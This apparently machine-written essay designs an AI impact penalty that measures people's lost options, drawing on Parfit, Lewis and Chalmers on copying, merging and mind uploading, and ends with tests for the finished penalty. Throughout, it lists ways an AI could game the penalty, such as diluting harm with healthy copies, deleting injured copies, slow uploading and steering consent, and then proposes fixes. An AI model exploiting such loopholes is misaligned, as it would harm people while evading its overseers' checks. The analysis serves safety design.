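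If the whole pie is handed over, the other five lose 160 units in total, while each of the hundred gains 31, or 3,100 in total. Maximising the average leads to the same decision, because the average over all 105 people rises from 32 to 60. This holds even though everyone will have digested the pie long before the operation.

An impact penalty could go wrong in the same way. If a new bus route makes Ana worse off by 0.3 and she is due to become a hundred people next month, counting all hundred now gives a loss of 30. The AI would sacrifice almost anyone else's route to keep Ana's, and people would have a reason to book operations to get better bus service.

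Lewis counts people by the stages they have at a given time, which gives six people at the table. Briggs and Nolan doubt that this can rescue a moral theory, which has to consider all times. They find it more promising to add up the welfare of stages instead of people. One objection to this, which they take from the philosophers Michael Slote and David Velleman, is that a life that climbs from misery to contentment seems better than the same life in reverse, although its stages are just as good. This objection matters for a theory of the good life, but much less for a penalty on lost options.

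A penalty that the program recalculates at every step already works with stages, so the program should give Ana one row until the copies separate and one row per copy afterwards. It should apply the same rule at each simulated step of a rollout that includes the operation.

The program also should not add a row whenever someone's character has changed enough. Lewis imagined a Methuselah who lives for 969 years and whose memories and personality change completely every 137 years. On Lewis's theory, every stretch of 137 years is a different person, so if time is infinitely divisible, infinitely many people share Methuselah's 300th birthday. Briggs and Nolan add two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, to the birthday party. Bill and Ted have no weight in an average over infinitely many people, so the average would justify forcing them to do any amount of work in the mines to get Methuselah a diamond.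 A program that counts the people who are separately alive at each moment has only three rows for this party.

### Weights that add up to one

Even if each copy has a separate row, we still have to choose the weights. If a hundred copies of Ana each have a weight of 1, an action that lowers each copy's options by 0.01 adds 1 to the penalty, while taking away all of Ben's options adds only 0.6. This may be right if the copies are a hundred people with lives of their own, but it seems odd a minute after the copying, when their thoughts have hardly diverged. Giving every copy full weight would also let anyone who could pay for copies buy a larger share of the AI's protection.

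Giving each copy a weight of 1/100 removes that advantage. The same action now adds 0.01 in total, as it would for one person, and the number of copies makes no difference as long as they are equally well off. But each copy then counts for a hundredth as much as Ben. If the weight applies to deaths too, killing one copy adds L/100, even after that copy has spent ten years in another town with a family and a job.

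Thornley argues against using such weights for welfare. Anna's life would be worth 80 if she didn't split. Alternatively, she could have a poor start worth 10 and then split into Lefty, whose remaining life is worth 90, and Righty, whose remaining life is worth 10. If only Lefty existed, the total would be 100, which is better for Anna than 80, and adding Righty's mildly good life can hardly make things worse for her. A split in which Lefty and Righty each get 60 seems better still, since it is more equal and has a higher total. So this even split should be better for Anna than no split. With half-weights, however, it is worth 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 she would get without splitting.

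Thornley's other example is closer to what an AI might do. Suppose only Lefty will exist, with a life worth −100. Anna can arrange for Righty to exist as well, but Lefty's life will then be worth −180 and Righty's −10. Almost anyone would say this makes things worse, yet with half-weights the total improves from −100 to −95. The same problem arises with options, even though they can't fall below 0. An AI that has lowered Ana's options to 0.2 has a loss of 0.6. If it lowers them to 0 and adds a healthy copy at 0.8, the half-weighted loss is 0.4. Weights that add up to one stop the AI from gaining just by increasing the number of copies, but it can still reduce the measured loss by harming one person further and adding a healthy copy.

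### How far the copies have grown apart

The case for shared weights is strongest when the copies have barely separated. Parfit imagines being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways to tackle the last problem, tries one with each half, then reunites his mind and writes out the better answer. He has one body and the division lasts minutes, so it's natural to say that only one person took the exam. That description would be hard to defend if the division were permanent, with two bodies living far apart.

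There is no clear border in between. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a surgeon with many switches, each of which replaces a few of the patient's memories or traits with Napoleon's. It's hard to believe that the patient survives a certain number of switches but not one more. Copies grow apart through experience instead of surgery, but a weight that jumped from a half to 1 at some moment would be just as arbitrary.

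A designer could let the weights rise gradually. For n copies that separated a time t ago, let

w = 1/n + (1 − 1/n) · min(t/m, 1)

where m is the time after which they count as fully separate people, say a day. The loss for the whole group is then

max(largest single loss, w · sum of the losses)

For the copies at 0.7 and 0.2, the weighted sum is 0.35 at first and 0.7 a day later. The largest single loss is 0.6, so the group's loss starts at 0.6 and ends at 0.7. For a hundred copies at 0.7, the group's loss rises from 0.1 to 10. The first term, the largest single loss, prevents dilution, because an injury that causes a loss of 0.6 still counts as at least 0.6 after the AI makes a healthy copy. Nobody has tested this formula. A designer who doesn't expect brief, harmless divisions can set w = 1.

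Elapsed time is a crude measure of how much the copies differ, but it is harder to manipulate than a psychological measure. If weights depended on how psychologically alike the copies were, the AI could keep their combined weight low by giving them the same experiences.

Copies also become less connected to the person they came from over time, and this shouldn't lower their weight. Parfit separates *connectedness*, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention, from *continuity*, which needs only an overlapping chain of such links. He imagines beings that reproduce by dividing. Each is as close to its immediate offspring as you are to yourself tomorrow, but after enough divisions there may be no direct links left. Most of us are also less connected to ourselves in old age than to ourselves next year, and in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976)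 Parfit argues that it need not be irrational to care less about the distant future for that reason. A penalty shouldn't give copies less weight as their connectedness fades, just as it shouldn't grade Chi's match by how much university has changed Chi.

The stepwise baseline makes much of this easier. One step after the operation, both copies also exist in the baseline, so the program matches each with itself. It has to compare one person with several only at the step when the AI makes the copies, and in the rollouts that start there. Under the full inaction baseline, it has to keep making that comparison for as long as the AI runs.

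### When the AI prevents the copying

The split can also happen in the baseline. Suppose a hospital would have operated on Ana, producing copies at 0.7 and 0.2, but the AI's actions prevent the operation and Ana lives on with 0.8. A one-to-one rule pairs Ana with one copy and counts the other as missing. If the program treats missing people as dead, the AI incurs the charge L for killing someone who never existed, and it can avoid the charge by letting the operation go ahead or by making a copy itself. The sum rule also gives a loss of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Comparing each baseline copy with Ana gives a loss of 0, since neither copy would have had more than 0.8.

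A copy that was never made is much like a child who was never conceived, so the program should record it as never made, not as dead. If Ana wanted the operation, the penalty can still include her disappointment, because being copied is a goal she could have attained in the baseline but can't now.

Adding up the losses of all the baseline's copies would bring back the trouble with the pie. Suppose a hundred copies would each have had 0.9, and the one actual Ana has 0.6. The differences add up to 30, although only one person is worse off, and only by 0.3. The AI would have to give Ana priority over the whole town because of a split that never happens. Thornley rejects a revised version of Lewis's theory for a similar reason. In that version, both people exist even if nobody operates, so an unsplit life worth −100 counts as two such lives. Splitting Anna into two people at −99 then makes each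 better off, even though it nearly doubles the suffering.

The program should therefore have one row for each person who lives or has died in the actual world. If several baseline copies correspond to that person, comparing them with the best-off copy errs on the side of protecting them, and gives a loss of 0.3 here. If the operation takes place in both worlds, the copy with the left half of Ana's brain in one world matches the copy with the left half in the other.

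### When the AI deletes a copy

If the program drops a copy's row when the copy dies, deleting the copy at 0.2 lowers Ana's total loss from 0.7 to 0.1. The last section's penalty for deaths prevents this, but some philosophers would question whether deleting one copy of several is as bad as an ordinary death.

In Parfit's Branch-Line Case, a machine scans you on Earth and builds an exact replica of you on Mars. The scan leaves you alive but damages your heart, so you will die within days. Your replica, who will live another forty years, promises to look after your family and finish your book. Parfit argues that your situation is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people feel that it is nearly as bad as ordinary death.

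Lewis reaches a similar conclusion from his own theory. Suppose one copy dies soon after a split and the other lives for many years. Parfit objected that, on Lewis's theory, these were two people all along, so the one who dies early survives only through the wrong person. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that the two share every thought before the split, so neither can want survival for itself alone. They can only want at least one of them to survive (the weak desire) or all of them to survive (the strong desire). Lewis thinks the weak desire is the one that matters. He tests this with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber, in which a clinic records your mind from time to time and plays the latest recording into a fresh body if you die. If that would more or less satisfy you, your desire is mainly the weak one.

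This reply depends on the two sharing their thoughts, and they stop sharing them when they separate. From then on, nothing in Lewis's argument prevents a copy from wanting to go on living, whatever happens to the other. That is a reason to let the charge for deletion grow with the time since the split. The program could keep the copy's last loss in the sum and add

L · min(t/m, 1)

where m is again a day. Keeping the last loss means that the AI can't reduce its penalty by deleting a copy it has already harmed. The new term has to stay outside the weights, so that having many copies doesn't make each deletion cheaper. Running a thousand copies for an hour each and then deleting them adds about 42L, as much as running 42 copies for a day each. The AI therefore can't save anything by dividing the same work among more copies with shorter lives.

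The discount should apply only while another copy survives, because the argument for it assumes that someone carries on. It also shouldn't apply to the body Ana had at the branch point, unless the designer is sure that Parfit is right about the Branch-Line Case. Otherwise the AI could copy Ana, delete the original a second later and incur almost no penalty.

The program also has to check for deletions at every simulated step. If it checks only before and after an action, an AI could make a copy, use it and delete it within that action, and the copy would never appear in any row.

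### When two copies merge

Merging is splitting in reverse, and on Lewis's theory it involves two people who come to share their later stages. Parfit imagines two bodies growing into one while both people are unconscious. The person who wakes up has the memories of both. Compatible wishes survive, so if one person wanted to see Venice and the other Padua, the new person wants to see both. Opposed traits cancel out, so a committed Labour voter and a committed Conservative become a floating voter. Parfit thinks this is neither clearly survival nor clearly the failure to survive. He compares it to marriage, where two people can choose each other carefully and know roughly what they will become.

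Suppose Ana's two copies, at 0.7 and 0.2, merge into one person at 0.7. Under the full inaction baseline, the loss falls from 0.7 to 0.1, which gives the AI a reason to merge them whether or not they want this. Under the stepwise baseline, the two copies are still separate, so a one-to-one rule counts one of them as dead, while comparing each copy with the merged person gives a loss of 0.

If two copies separated an hour ago, merging them should count as a loss of about 0, since it resembles the end of Parfit's exam. After ten years apart, a merger ends at least one separate life. The simplest treatment is to assign merging two copies the same loss as deleting one, with the loss growing in the same way over the first day after they separate. Because the merged person keeps both sets of memories, a designer could reasonably set the loss lower than for a deletion, but not so low that the AI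 gains by merging people who have made separate lives.

People who were never copies of each other should get no discount. If Ben, with options of 0.6, and Chi, with 0.5, merged into one person with 0.7, comparing each of them with the result would show no loss. Likewise, an AI could merge a whole town into one person with options of 1 and incur no penalty. Adding a penalty of at least L for each person the merger removes from the count prevents this, so merging n people into one adds at least (n − 1) · L.

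## Decide whether an upload is the same person with the same options

If the AI uploads Ana, so that a computer runs a detailed model of her brain, and the program records her options as 0.9, that value depends on two judgments, either of which could be wrong on its own. The first is that the emulation is Ana, and the second is that 0.9 means the same for software on a server as for someone with a body, a job and a flat.

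*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three forms of uploading. In *destructive* uploading, technicians freeze the brain, analyze it layer by layer, and load a record of its neurons and connections into a computer. In *gradual* uploading, tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it, and take its place, until no neurons remain. In *non-destructive* uploading, a scanner records the brain and leaves it intact, but Chalmers saw no near-term technology that could do this.

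Non-destructive uploading leaves an original and a copy, so the program can treat it like any other duplication. If the AI then kills the original, the result is the same as after a destructive upload. Both routes therefore need the same penalty, or the AI will choose the one with the lower penalty.

Nobody can yet upload a person, or even a fly. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues explain in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that mapping every connection means slicing up a dead brain, and that the largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026) presents the largest map so far, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 simplified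 fly neurons that steers a virtual body but largely leaves out learning and hormonal changes. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts a human brain on a computer within the next few decades. If an AI's simulated futures reach that far, its designer needs a rule for uploads before they exist.

### Is the upload Ana?

On *biological* theories of identity, a person survives only as long as their brain or living body does, so destroying Ana's brain kills her, whatever the computer does afterwards. On *psychological* theories, her memories, intentions and character must continue, with earlier mental states causing later ones. A good enough emulation could meet this condition.

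Chalmers adds that if the upload isn't conscious, Ana arguably no longer exists. Some philosophers think only living things can be conscious, while others, including Chalmers, think consciousness depends on how a system is organized. He asks us to imagine replacing Ana's neurons one at a time with circuits that behave identically. If her consciousness faded along the way, she would keep insisting that nothing had changed while losing most of her experience. If it vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both hard to believe, and concludes that the final, fully artificial system would be conscious too. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, the text of a 2026 talk, rejects the whole approach, arguing that it confuses an abstract description of a mind with the mind itself, which is something a body does.

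Even a conscious upload might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same kind of conscious states as he does. The twin is still a different person, so killing Chalmers would end his life even if the twin survived.

Chalmers's argument against survival starts from the non-destructive case, in which a scan leaves Dave's brain intact and there are then a biological Dave and a digital one. Most of us would say the biological one is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. But if the digital one isn't Dave while the brain survives, it's hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. On a closest-continuer theory, he does become Dave when the brain is destroyed, but Chalmers thinks people who believe in survival do better to call the non-destructive case a split, in which Dave survives as both.

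The argument for survival starts with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave surely survives each operation, so he is still Dave after 100 months, when his brain is wholly artificial. It would be odd if the same process killed him when it took hours or seconds, which suggests that he would also survive having everything replaced at once. One reply is that Dave survives each operation only to a degree and slowly fades away, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too. Chalmers prefers the reply that the intermediate stages are essential. A ship whose owner replaces the planks one by one stays the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one.

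Chalmers leans towards the view that people survive uploading, but he would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that people survive gradual uploading, and certain that it is the safest form. Wiley and Koene (2015) argue against preferring gradual uploading in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*.

An impact penalty can accidentally create the same preference. Under the stepwise baseline, the two worlds differ by at most one month's operation, so each month's loss is close to 0, and so is the total after 100 months. Destroying and scanning the brain in one step can incur the penalty for a full death. If Chalmers is right, this steers the AI towards the safer method. If biological theories are right, the AI can kill Ana with almost no penalty by uploading her slowly. Using the larger of the losses against the stepwise and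 full inaction baselines, as suggested for rescues, fixes this because the full inaction baseline still contains Ana with an intact brain.

Philosophers are far from agreement on whether an upload is the same person. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which about a thousand philosophers answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Their answers are shown below, next to those about a *teletransporter*, a machine that rebuilds a person from new matter.

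| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

In the same survey, 43.7% favored a psychological theory of identity and only 19.1% a biological one, so the majority who answered "death" can't all be biological theorists. The gap between the rows suggests that some philosophers think a person could survive in new matter but not as software. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, and Bourget and Chalmers warn of selection bias. They also don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, so a designer shouldn't simply treat 27.5% as the probability that a person survives uploading.

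### What the matching rules make of it

Under a label rule, the programmer determines the answer in advance. Ana counts as alive if the emulation inherits her index and as dead if it gets a new one. The stored fingerprints and genome can catch a wrong label on a living body, but they are useless here because an emulation has neither.

To apply the descent rule to an upload, the designer has to decide what must continue for Ana to be the same person, a choice they could postpone for ordinary lives. Ana's line ends at the scan if her brain has to continue, but it runs through the scan into the computer if her memories and character are enough.

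A similarity rule that compares memories and character will also match the upload to Ana, but it will match anything else that resembles her closely enough.

| What exists once Ana's brain is gone | Descent through the brain | Descent through memories and character | Similarity of memories and character |
|---|---|---|---|
| An emulation made from a full scan | Not Ana | Ana | Ana |
| A language model trained on Ana's diary | Not Ana | Not Ana, if a diary preserves too little | Ana, if the imitation is good |
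| An exact duplicate that arose by chance, with no scan | Not Ana | Not Ana | Ana |

The diary example comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who use it to distinguish *simulation*, which reproduces a system's outputs, from *emulation*, which reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. A model trained on a diary can copy its author's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the author would either recall the event or say that it couldn't.

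A harder test can expose a crude lookalike, if someone runs it. Ordinary behavior may reveal little, as Eon's virtual fly shows. The fly walks, grooms itself and feeds, and Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the virtual body comes with built-in controllers for walking and grooming. A short script telling it to groom when dusty and eat when it finds sugar would have produced much the same video.

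No test can distinguish the chance duplicate in the last row from a true upload, because the two have the same features and differ only in their history. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes *types* from *tokens*. Two copies of a novel are the same type but different tokens, and Walker thinks that uploading preserves the type of person but not the token, a loss that may be worth accepting. A similarity rule can match only types, but a penalty for harming Ana has to be about the token, since one particular person lost her life.

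The practical danger is that lookalikes will be much cheaper to make than uploads. Under a similarity rule, an AI could kill Ana, train a chatbot on her messages, and incur no loss so long as the chatbot's options came to at least 0.8. To prevent this, the program should count something as a possible Ana only if records that the AI can't alter trace it back to a detailed scan of her brain. The designer still has to specify how detailed the scan must be. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent AI might reconstruct someone from brain images, videos and writings, so there is no natural line between a scan and a diary. Product names can also mislead. Stanford University plans a "digital twin" of the human brain, but according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team will train it on imaging data from roughly 100 people, so it won't be the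 twin of anyone in particular.

### What counts as an option for software

Suppose everyone agrees that the upload is Ana. Whether she has lost anything depends on the list of goals. She can no longer eat a meal or give birth, but she may be able to think a hundred times faster and move to another continent in seconds.

Suppose Ana scores 0.8 in the baseline, both on goals that need a biological body and on all the others, while her upload scores 0.2 on the first group and 1 on the second. The last two columns show the truncated loss when the program averages over goals before comparing the two worlds, and when it compares the worlds goal by goal and then averages the losses.

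| Share of goals that need a body | Ana in the baseline | Her upload | Loss, averaging first | Loss, comparing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A quarter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.15 |
| An eighth | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.075 |
| None | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Ana is the same in every row, but the loss ranges from 0.6 to 0 because the list of goals changes. An author who lists mostly office work will find that uploading benefits people, while one who lists gardening and time with grandchildren will find that it severely limits them. Averaging first also lets a gain in one kind of goal cancel a loss in another.

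Comparing goal by goal fixes the second problem but would count too many ordinary changes as harm, because almost any change makes some goals harder to reach and others easier. Moving to the coast would count as harm to a keen skier. For uploads, the stricter method seems worth using, because people gain and lose so much by being uploaded and nobody can say what the right list of goals is. It never gives a smaller loss than averaging first, so the AI can't lower its penalty by turning people into software to have them scored this way.

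The scale used to score each goal matters as much as the list of goals. Suppose one goal is to read widely, and Ana and Ben each read 50 books a year. If the top of the scale is the 100 books that the best human reader manages, both score 0.5. If it is the 5,000 books that a fast upload could read, both score 0.01. An AI that took away all of Ben's books would then incur a loss of 0.01 on that goal instead of 0.5, even though Ben has nothing to do with uploading. The top of the scale should therefore stay where it was for people at the branch point, and an upload that exceeds it should score 1.

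The program should average an upload's options over calendar time rather than the time the upload experiences. Suppose Ana's upload has options of 0.9 while it runs, but the AI pauses it for half the year. Her options average 0.45 over the calendar year but 0.9 over the time she experiences. If the program used experienced time, the AI could pause her for a century without penalty while everyone she knew grew old and died. Calendar time also accounts for running speed, because an upload that runs too slowly to hold a conversation will miss any goal with a deadline. If a pause lasts beyond the end of the rollout, the program should count it as a death. Otherwise, the AI could avoid the penalty for killing people by putting them into storage.

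If the program scores Ana on whatever she currently wants, an AI could raise her score to 1 by editing her to want very little. The goals therefore have to be a fixed range chosen before the upload, and they should include refusing an edit and leaving the server. An upload whose operator can rewrite or delete it at any moment would then score low on those goals, however fast it thinks.

The score also depends on equipment outside the emulated brain. Chalmers supposes an upload could have artificial limbs in the physical world or a body in a virtual one, so the designer has to decide whether a virtual swim counts as swimming. In Eon's demonstration, the brain model outputs only rough commands such as "turn" or "groom", and the engineers set by hand how strongly each signal moved the body. Better controllers would have given the same emulated brain more options.

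### When nobody knows whether the upload is Ana

Suppose the AI destroys Ana's brain and starts an upload with options of 0.9. In the baseline, Ana has 0.8. The designer gives a probability of 0.6 that the upload is Ana, perhaps because there seems to be an 80% chance that it is conscious and, if it is, a 75% chance that it is the same person. Counting a dead person's options as 0, the expected truncated loss is

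0.6 · max(0.8 − 0.9, 0) + 0.4 · max(0.8 − 0, 0) = 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32

A cautious rule takes the worse of the two readings, in which Ana is dead, and gives 0.8.

The program has to calculate the loss under each reading before averaging. If it averaged Ana's options first, it would get 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.54 and a loss of only 0.26, because her gain of 0.1 in the reading where she survives would offset part of the loss from her death in the other.

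The expected loss changes with the evidence. If work in neuroscience and philosophy someday raised the probability that the upload is the same person to 0.99, the expected loss would fall to 0.008, while the cautious rule would still give 0.8. The cautious rule also needs a limit on which views it counts. Chalmers mentions an extreme view, perhaps held by no one, on which a person ceases to exist when a single molecule in the brain is replaced. A rule that always assumed the worst would treat everybody as dying all the time. A designer could ignore any view with a probability below, say, 5%.

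One reason for caution is that mistakes about identity don't average out as ordinary risks do. If an AI uploads 1,000 people like Ana by the same method, the expected loss is 320, but the true loss is either 0 or 800, depending on whether the method preserves people. If it doesn't, nobody can undo the result, and people may not even notice, since the uploads will all say they feel fine.

An AI could also manipulate the probability. Chalmers expects most people to accept uploading once they see uploaded friends and relatives behaving normally. But in his thought experiment the replacements behave exactly as the originals would have, whether or not anyone is still conscious or still the same person. Public acceptance would therefore be weak evidence that uploading preserves consciousness or identity. An AI whose penalty fell as the public became convinced would have a reason to upload a few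 popular people first. The designer should set the probability by hand and let only people outside the AI's influence revise it.

With the fixed charge L for a death, the expected loss is 0.4 · L and the cautious loss is L. If L is 1,000, the losses are 400 and 1,000, and either is enough to stop an AI from uploading anyone on its own initiative. The choice between the rules matters mainly when someone has asked for an upload.

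Caution about Ana's death doesn't justify mistreating the upload, which may be a person even if it isn't Ana. From the next step on, it therefore needs its own row, with full weight and the full penalty for deletion. The program can consistently assume that the upload isn't Ana when checking whether she has died, and that it is a person when deciding whether anyone may delete it. Each assumption guards against the worse mistake.

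### Should Ana's consent matter?

Ana's consent doesn't affect whether the upload is her or whether destroying her brain kills her, but consent can change who may take the risk. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably prefer a 60% chance of surviving as software to certain death within a year, just as patients accept dangerous operations. This supports using the expected loss for people who have agreed and the cautious loss for everyone else.

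An AI that gets a lower penalty when people agree has a reason to persuade them, as it would with patients on ventilators. The upload's approval afterwards is no evidence, since a good lookalike would also thank the AI and insist it was Ana. The lower penalty should therefore apply only if Ana gave her consent to people independent of the AI, preferably before the branch point. Leaving the decision to Ana and her doctors is simplest. If they would have gone ahead without the AI, the upload exists in both worlds and adds nothing to the penalty.

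The AI can avoid part of the dispute by waiting to scan Ana's brain until she has died of natural causes, because then it hasn't shortened her life on any theory of identity. But Chalmers warns that death may destroy much of the brain's information, so waiting could make Ana lose her only chance of surviving as software.

### When the upload exists only in the baseline

The AI can also prevent an upload. Suppose a hospital is about to upload Ana destructively, but the AI diverts the electricity the hospital needs. In one version, Ana is healthy and lives on with options of 0.8. In the other, she is terminally ill and soon dies without the upload, so her options are 0, again counting the dead as 0.

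| What the AI does | Loss if uploads survive as the same person | Loss if they don't | Expected loss | Worse reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads Ana, who was healthy | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Prevents the upload of a healthy Ana | 0.1 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Prevents the upload of a dying Ana | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the AI has either deprived Ana of a small improvement or saved her life. In the third, it has either killed her or merely prevented the creation of a new person, whom the program should record as never created.

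The cautious rule takes the worse reading separately for each person, so it treats uploading as death in the first row and as survival in the third. Choosing one theory for the whole population, whichever gives the larger total, would remove this apparent inconsistency but create a loophole. Suppose the AI has already prevented the upload of a dying Ben, whose upload would also have had 0.9. The total is 0.9 if uploads survive and 0 if they don't, so the penalty is 0.9. If the AI now destructively uploads a healthy Ana as well, the total is still 0.9 if uploads survive and rises to 0.8 if they don't, so the penalty doesn't increase. The cautious rule gives a penalty of 1.7, which is more than any single theory of identity would give, but it leaves the AI with a reason to avoid harming either person.

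## Test what the finished penalty rewards

Each choice so far made sense in the example that motivated it, but a finished penalty combines them all and may reward something that no single choice would. A reviewer can check for this in a small simulated town before anyone deploys the AI.

Nobody knows the correct penalty for most plans, so the reviewer can't compare the program's answer with the right one. Software testers often have this problem. One solution is *metamorphic testing*, in which they change a program's input in a known way and check that the output changes as it should. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for AIs trained by reinforcement learning. For example, an AI that lands a spaceship should use more thrust if gravity is stronger, even if nobody can say exactly how much more. Similarly, we may not know what penalty a death deserves, but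 it should be higher than the penalty for losing a bus connection.

### Nine tests

1. The AI does nothing. The penalty should be 0.
2. The reviewer renumbers everyone. The penalty should not change.
3. The reviewer adds a random draw that nothing uses. The penalty should not change.
4. The AI kills someone who has very few options. The penalty should be higher than for taking away Ana's bus to work.
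5. The AI kills Ben after rescuing him. The killing should add to the penalty.
6. The AI kills Ana, and a similar stranger takes her place. The penalty should be at least as high as for killing Ana alone.
7. The AI injures Ana and makes a healthy copy of her. The penalty should be at least as high as for the injury alone.
8. The AI deletes a copy of Ana that has lived apart for years. The penalty should rise.
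9. The AI uploads Ana at her own request, which destroys her brain. The penalty should be lower than for killing her.

Tests 1 to 3 mostly catch programming errors. For Test 2, it is better to renumber people after both rollouts have finished. In the coupling scheme of Buffalo and colleagues, a person's number helps determine their luck, so renumbering before the run gives everyone different luck and may change the penalty for that reason alone. In a harder version of the test, the reviewer renumbers people in only one of the two worlds, as a database error or an AI with access to the register might.

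If the placebo draw in test 3 changes the penalty, the size of the change depends on the penalty's design. In the example of the thousand people who each survive with probability 0.5 in both worlds, without coupling, a matched penalty averages 250. A penalty on the fall in the town's total options averages only about 9, because most of the accidental gains and losses cancel. A reviewer could easily mistake a penalty of 9 for ordinary noise.

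Passing all nine tests doesn't prove that a penalty is sound. Gross and colleagues stress that relations of this kind are necessary for correctness but not sufficient, and that many are too weak to reveal faults. A penalty that is always 0 passes the first three tests, and so does one that forbids every action. The reviewer should therefore also check that harmless work adds little to the penalty. Rerouting Ana's bus, for example, should add only 0.3.

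### Four designs compared

The table applies the tests to four designs. All of them use truncated losses, weights of 1, shared random numbers and the stepwise inaction baseline with rollouts. They differ in how they match people:

- *Fixed labels* give every living body a number when the AI starts. The dead score 0, and copies and uploads made later get no number.
- *Descent with the best successor* compares Ana with the best-off person who continues her memories and character, and charges L if nobody does.
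- *Similarity with optimal assignment* pairs people by their features, and charges L for anyone in the baseline who has no partner.
- *Anonymous comparison* adds up everyone's options in each world and charges for any fall in the total.

The figures come from earlier examples. In test 2, Ana's options are 0.8 and Ben's are 0.2 in both worlds, and the reviewer swaps their numbers in the actual world only. The victim in test 4 has options of 0.1. Ben has 0.7 after the rescue. In test 7, Ana falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the copy has 0.8. The deleted copy has 0.2, and the upload has 0.9.

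| Test | Required | Fixed labels | Descent, best successor | Similarity | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. New numbers in one world | 0 | 0.6 (fails) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Unused random draw | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| 4. Killing someone with few options | above 0.3 | 0.1 (fails) | L | L | 0.1 (fails) |
| 5. Killing Ben after the rescue | above 0 | 0.7 | L | L | 0.7 |
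| 6. Replacing Ana | as for killing Ana | 0.8 | L | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| 7. Injuring and copying Ana | at least 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) | 0 (fails) |
| 8. Deleting an old copy | above 0 | 0 (fails) | L | L | 0.2 |
| 9. Uploading Ana with consent | less than for killing Ana | 0.8 (fails) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fixed labels fail test 2 because the program compares Ana with Ben after their numbers are swapped. Checking the stored fingerprints would catch this. The labels fail test 4 because the victim had only 0.1 to lose; the fixed charge L would correct this. In test 8, the copy has no number and therefore no row, so the program needs to issue new numbers at every step. In test 9, Ana's number stays with her body, so the upload receives the same penalty as a murder.

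Descent with the best successor fails only test 7. The healthy copy continues Ana and is better off than the injured Ana, so the program doesn't count the injured one. The penalty returns to 0.6 if the program compares each copy with 0.8 and adds up the losses, as recommended for copies.

The similarity rule fails test 6 because it pairs Ana with the stranger. The reviewer will miss this failure if the stranger already lives in the simulated town, because both worlds then contain the stranger, optimal assignment can use each person only once, and somebody in the baseline is left without a partner. The stranger therefore has to come from outside the simulation or be newly made. In test 7, the program pairs the baseline's Ana with the copy, which was made from a scan taken before the injury and so resembles her more closely than the injured Ana does. The injured Ana then counts as a newcomer,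 so her low options are not counted as a loss to anyone.

The anonymous comparison fails test 4 for the same reason fixed labels do. In test 6 the total stays the same, and in test 7 it rises from 0.8 to 1. Giving the weakest people more weight, as Heitzig and Potham do, doesn't fully fix the failure on test 4. With ξ = 1, killing someone who has 0.3 bits of power adds 0.19 to the sum in their formula, while taking one bit from someone who has two adds 0.25, so the inconvenience still counts as worse than the death.

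All four designs pass test 5 because of the baseline. They would all fail it with the full inaction baseline, as the rescue example showed. Descent and similarity would also stop penalizing the deletion of the copy, since that baseline contains only one Ana and the remaining copy can still be matched with her. The reviewer should therefore run all the tests against each baseline the designer is considering.

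### Let a program look for loopholes

The nine tests cover only the cases the reviewer thought of, but an AI trained to keep its penalty low may find others. Gross and colleagues also describe *search-based testing*, in which a program varies the starting conditions until it finds some that make the AI fail. For an impact penalty, the program could search for any extra act that lowers the penalty while leaving someone worse off and nobody better off. Killing Ana after she is injured would be such an act if the penalty left out people who had died.

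The search should include combinations of acts, since an AI might cancel a harm with a benefit. Alamdari and colleagues concede that even with their formula for avoiding harm, the best plan might be to cause damage and do just enough good to offset it. The offset is acceptable if the AI closes Ana's bus stop and gives her an equally good way to get to work. But if Ben gets the benefit instead, it should not reduce a matched penalty.

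The reviewer can also check that the trained AI turns down a reward smaller than the penalty. With β = 2 and L = 1,000, the penalty for a killing is 2,000 points, so the AI should decline a task that requires one and pays 1,500. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one, including some with deliberately extreme inputs. They compare this to running a trading program on historical prices and then on a simulated crash. A design that passes in a town of three people may still fail in a city where records are incomplete and many residents are hard for the program to tell apart.

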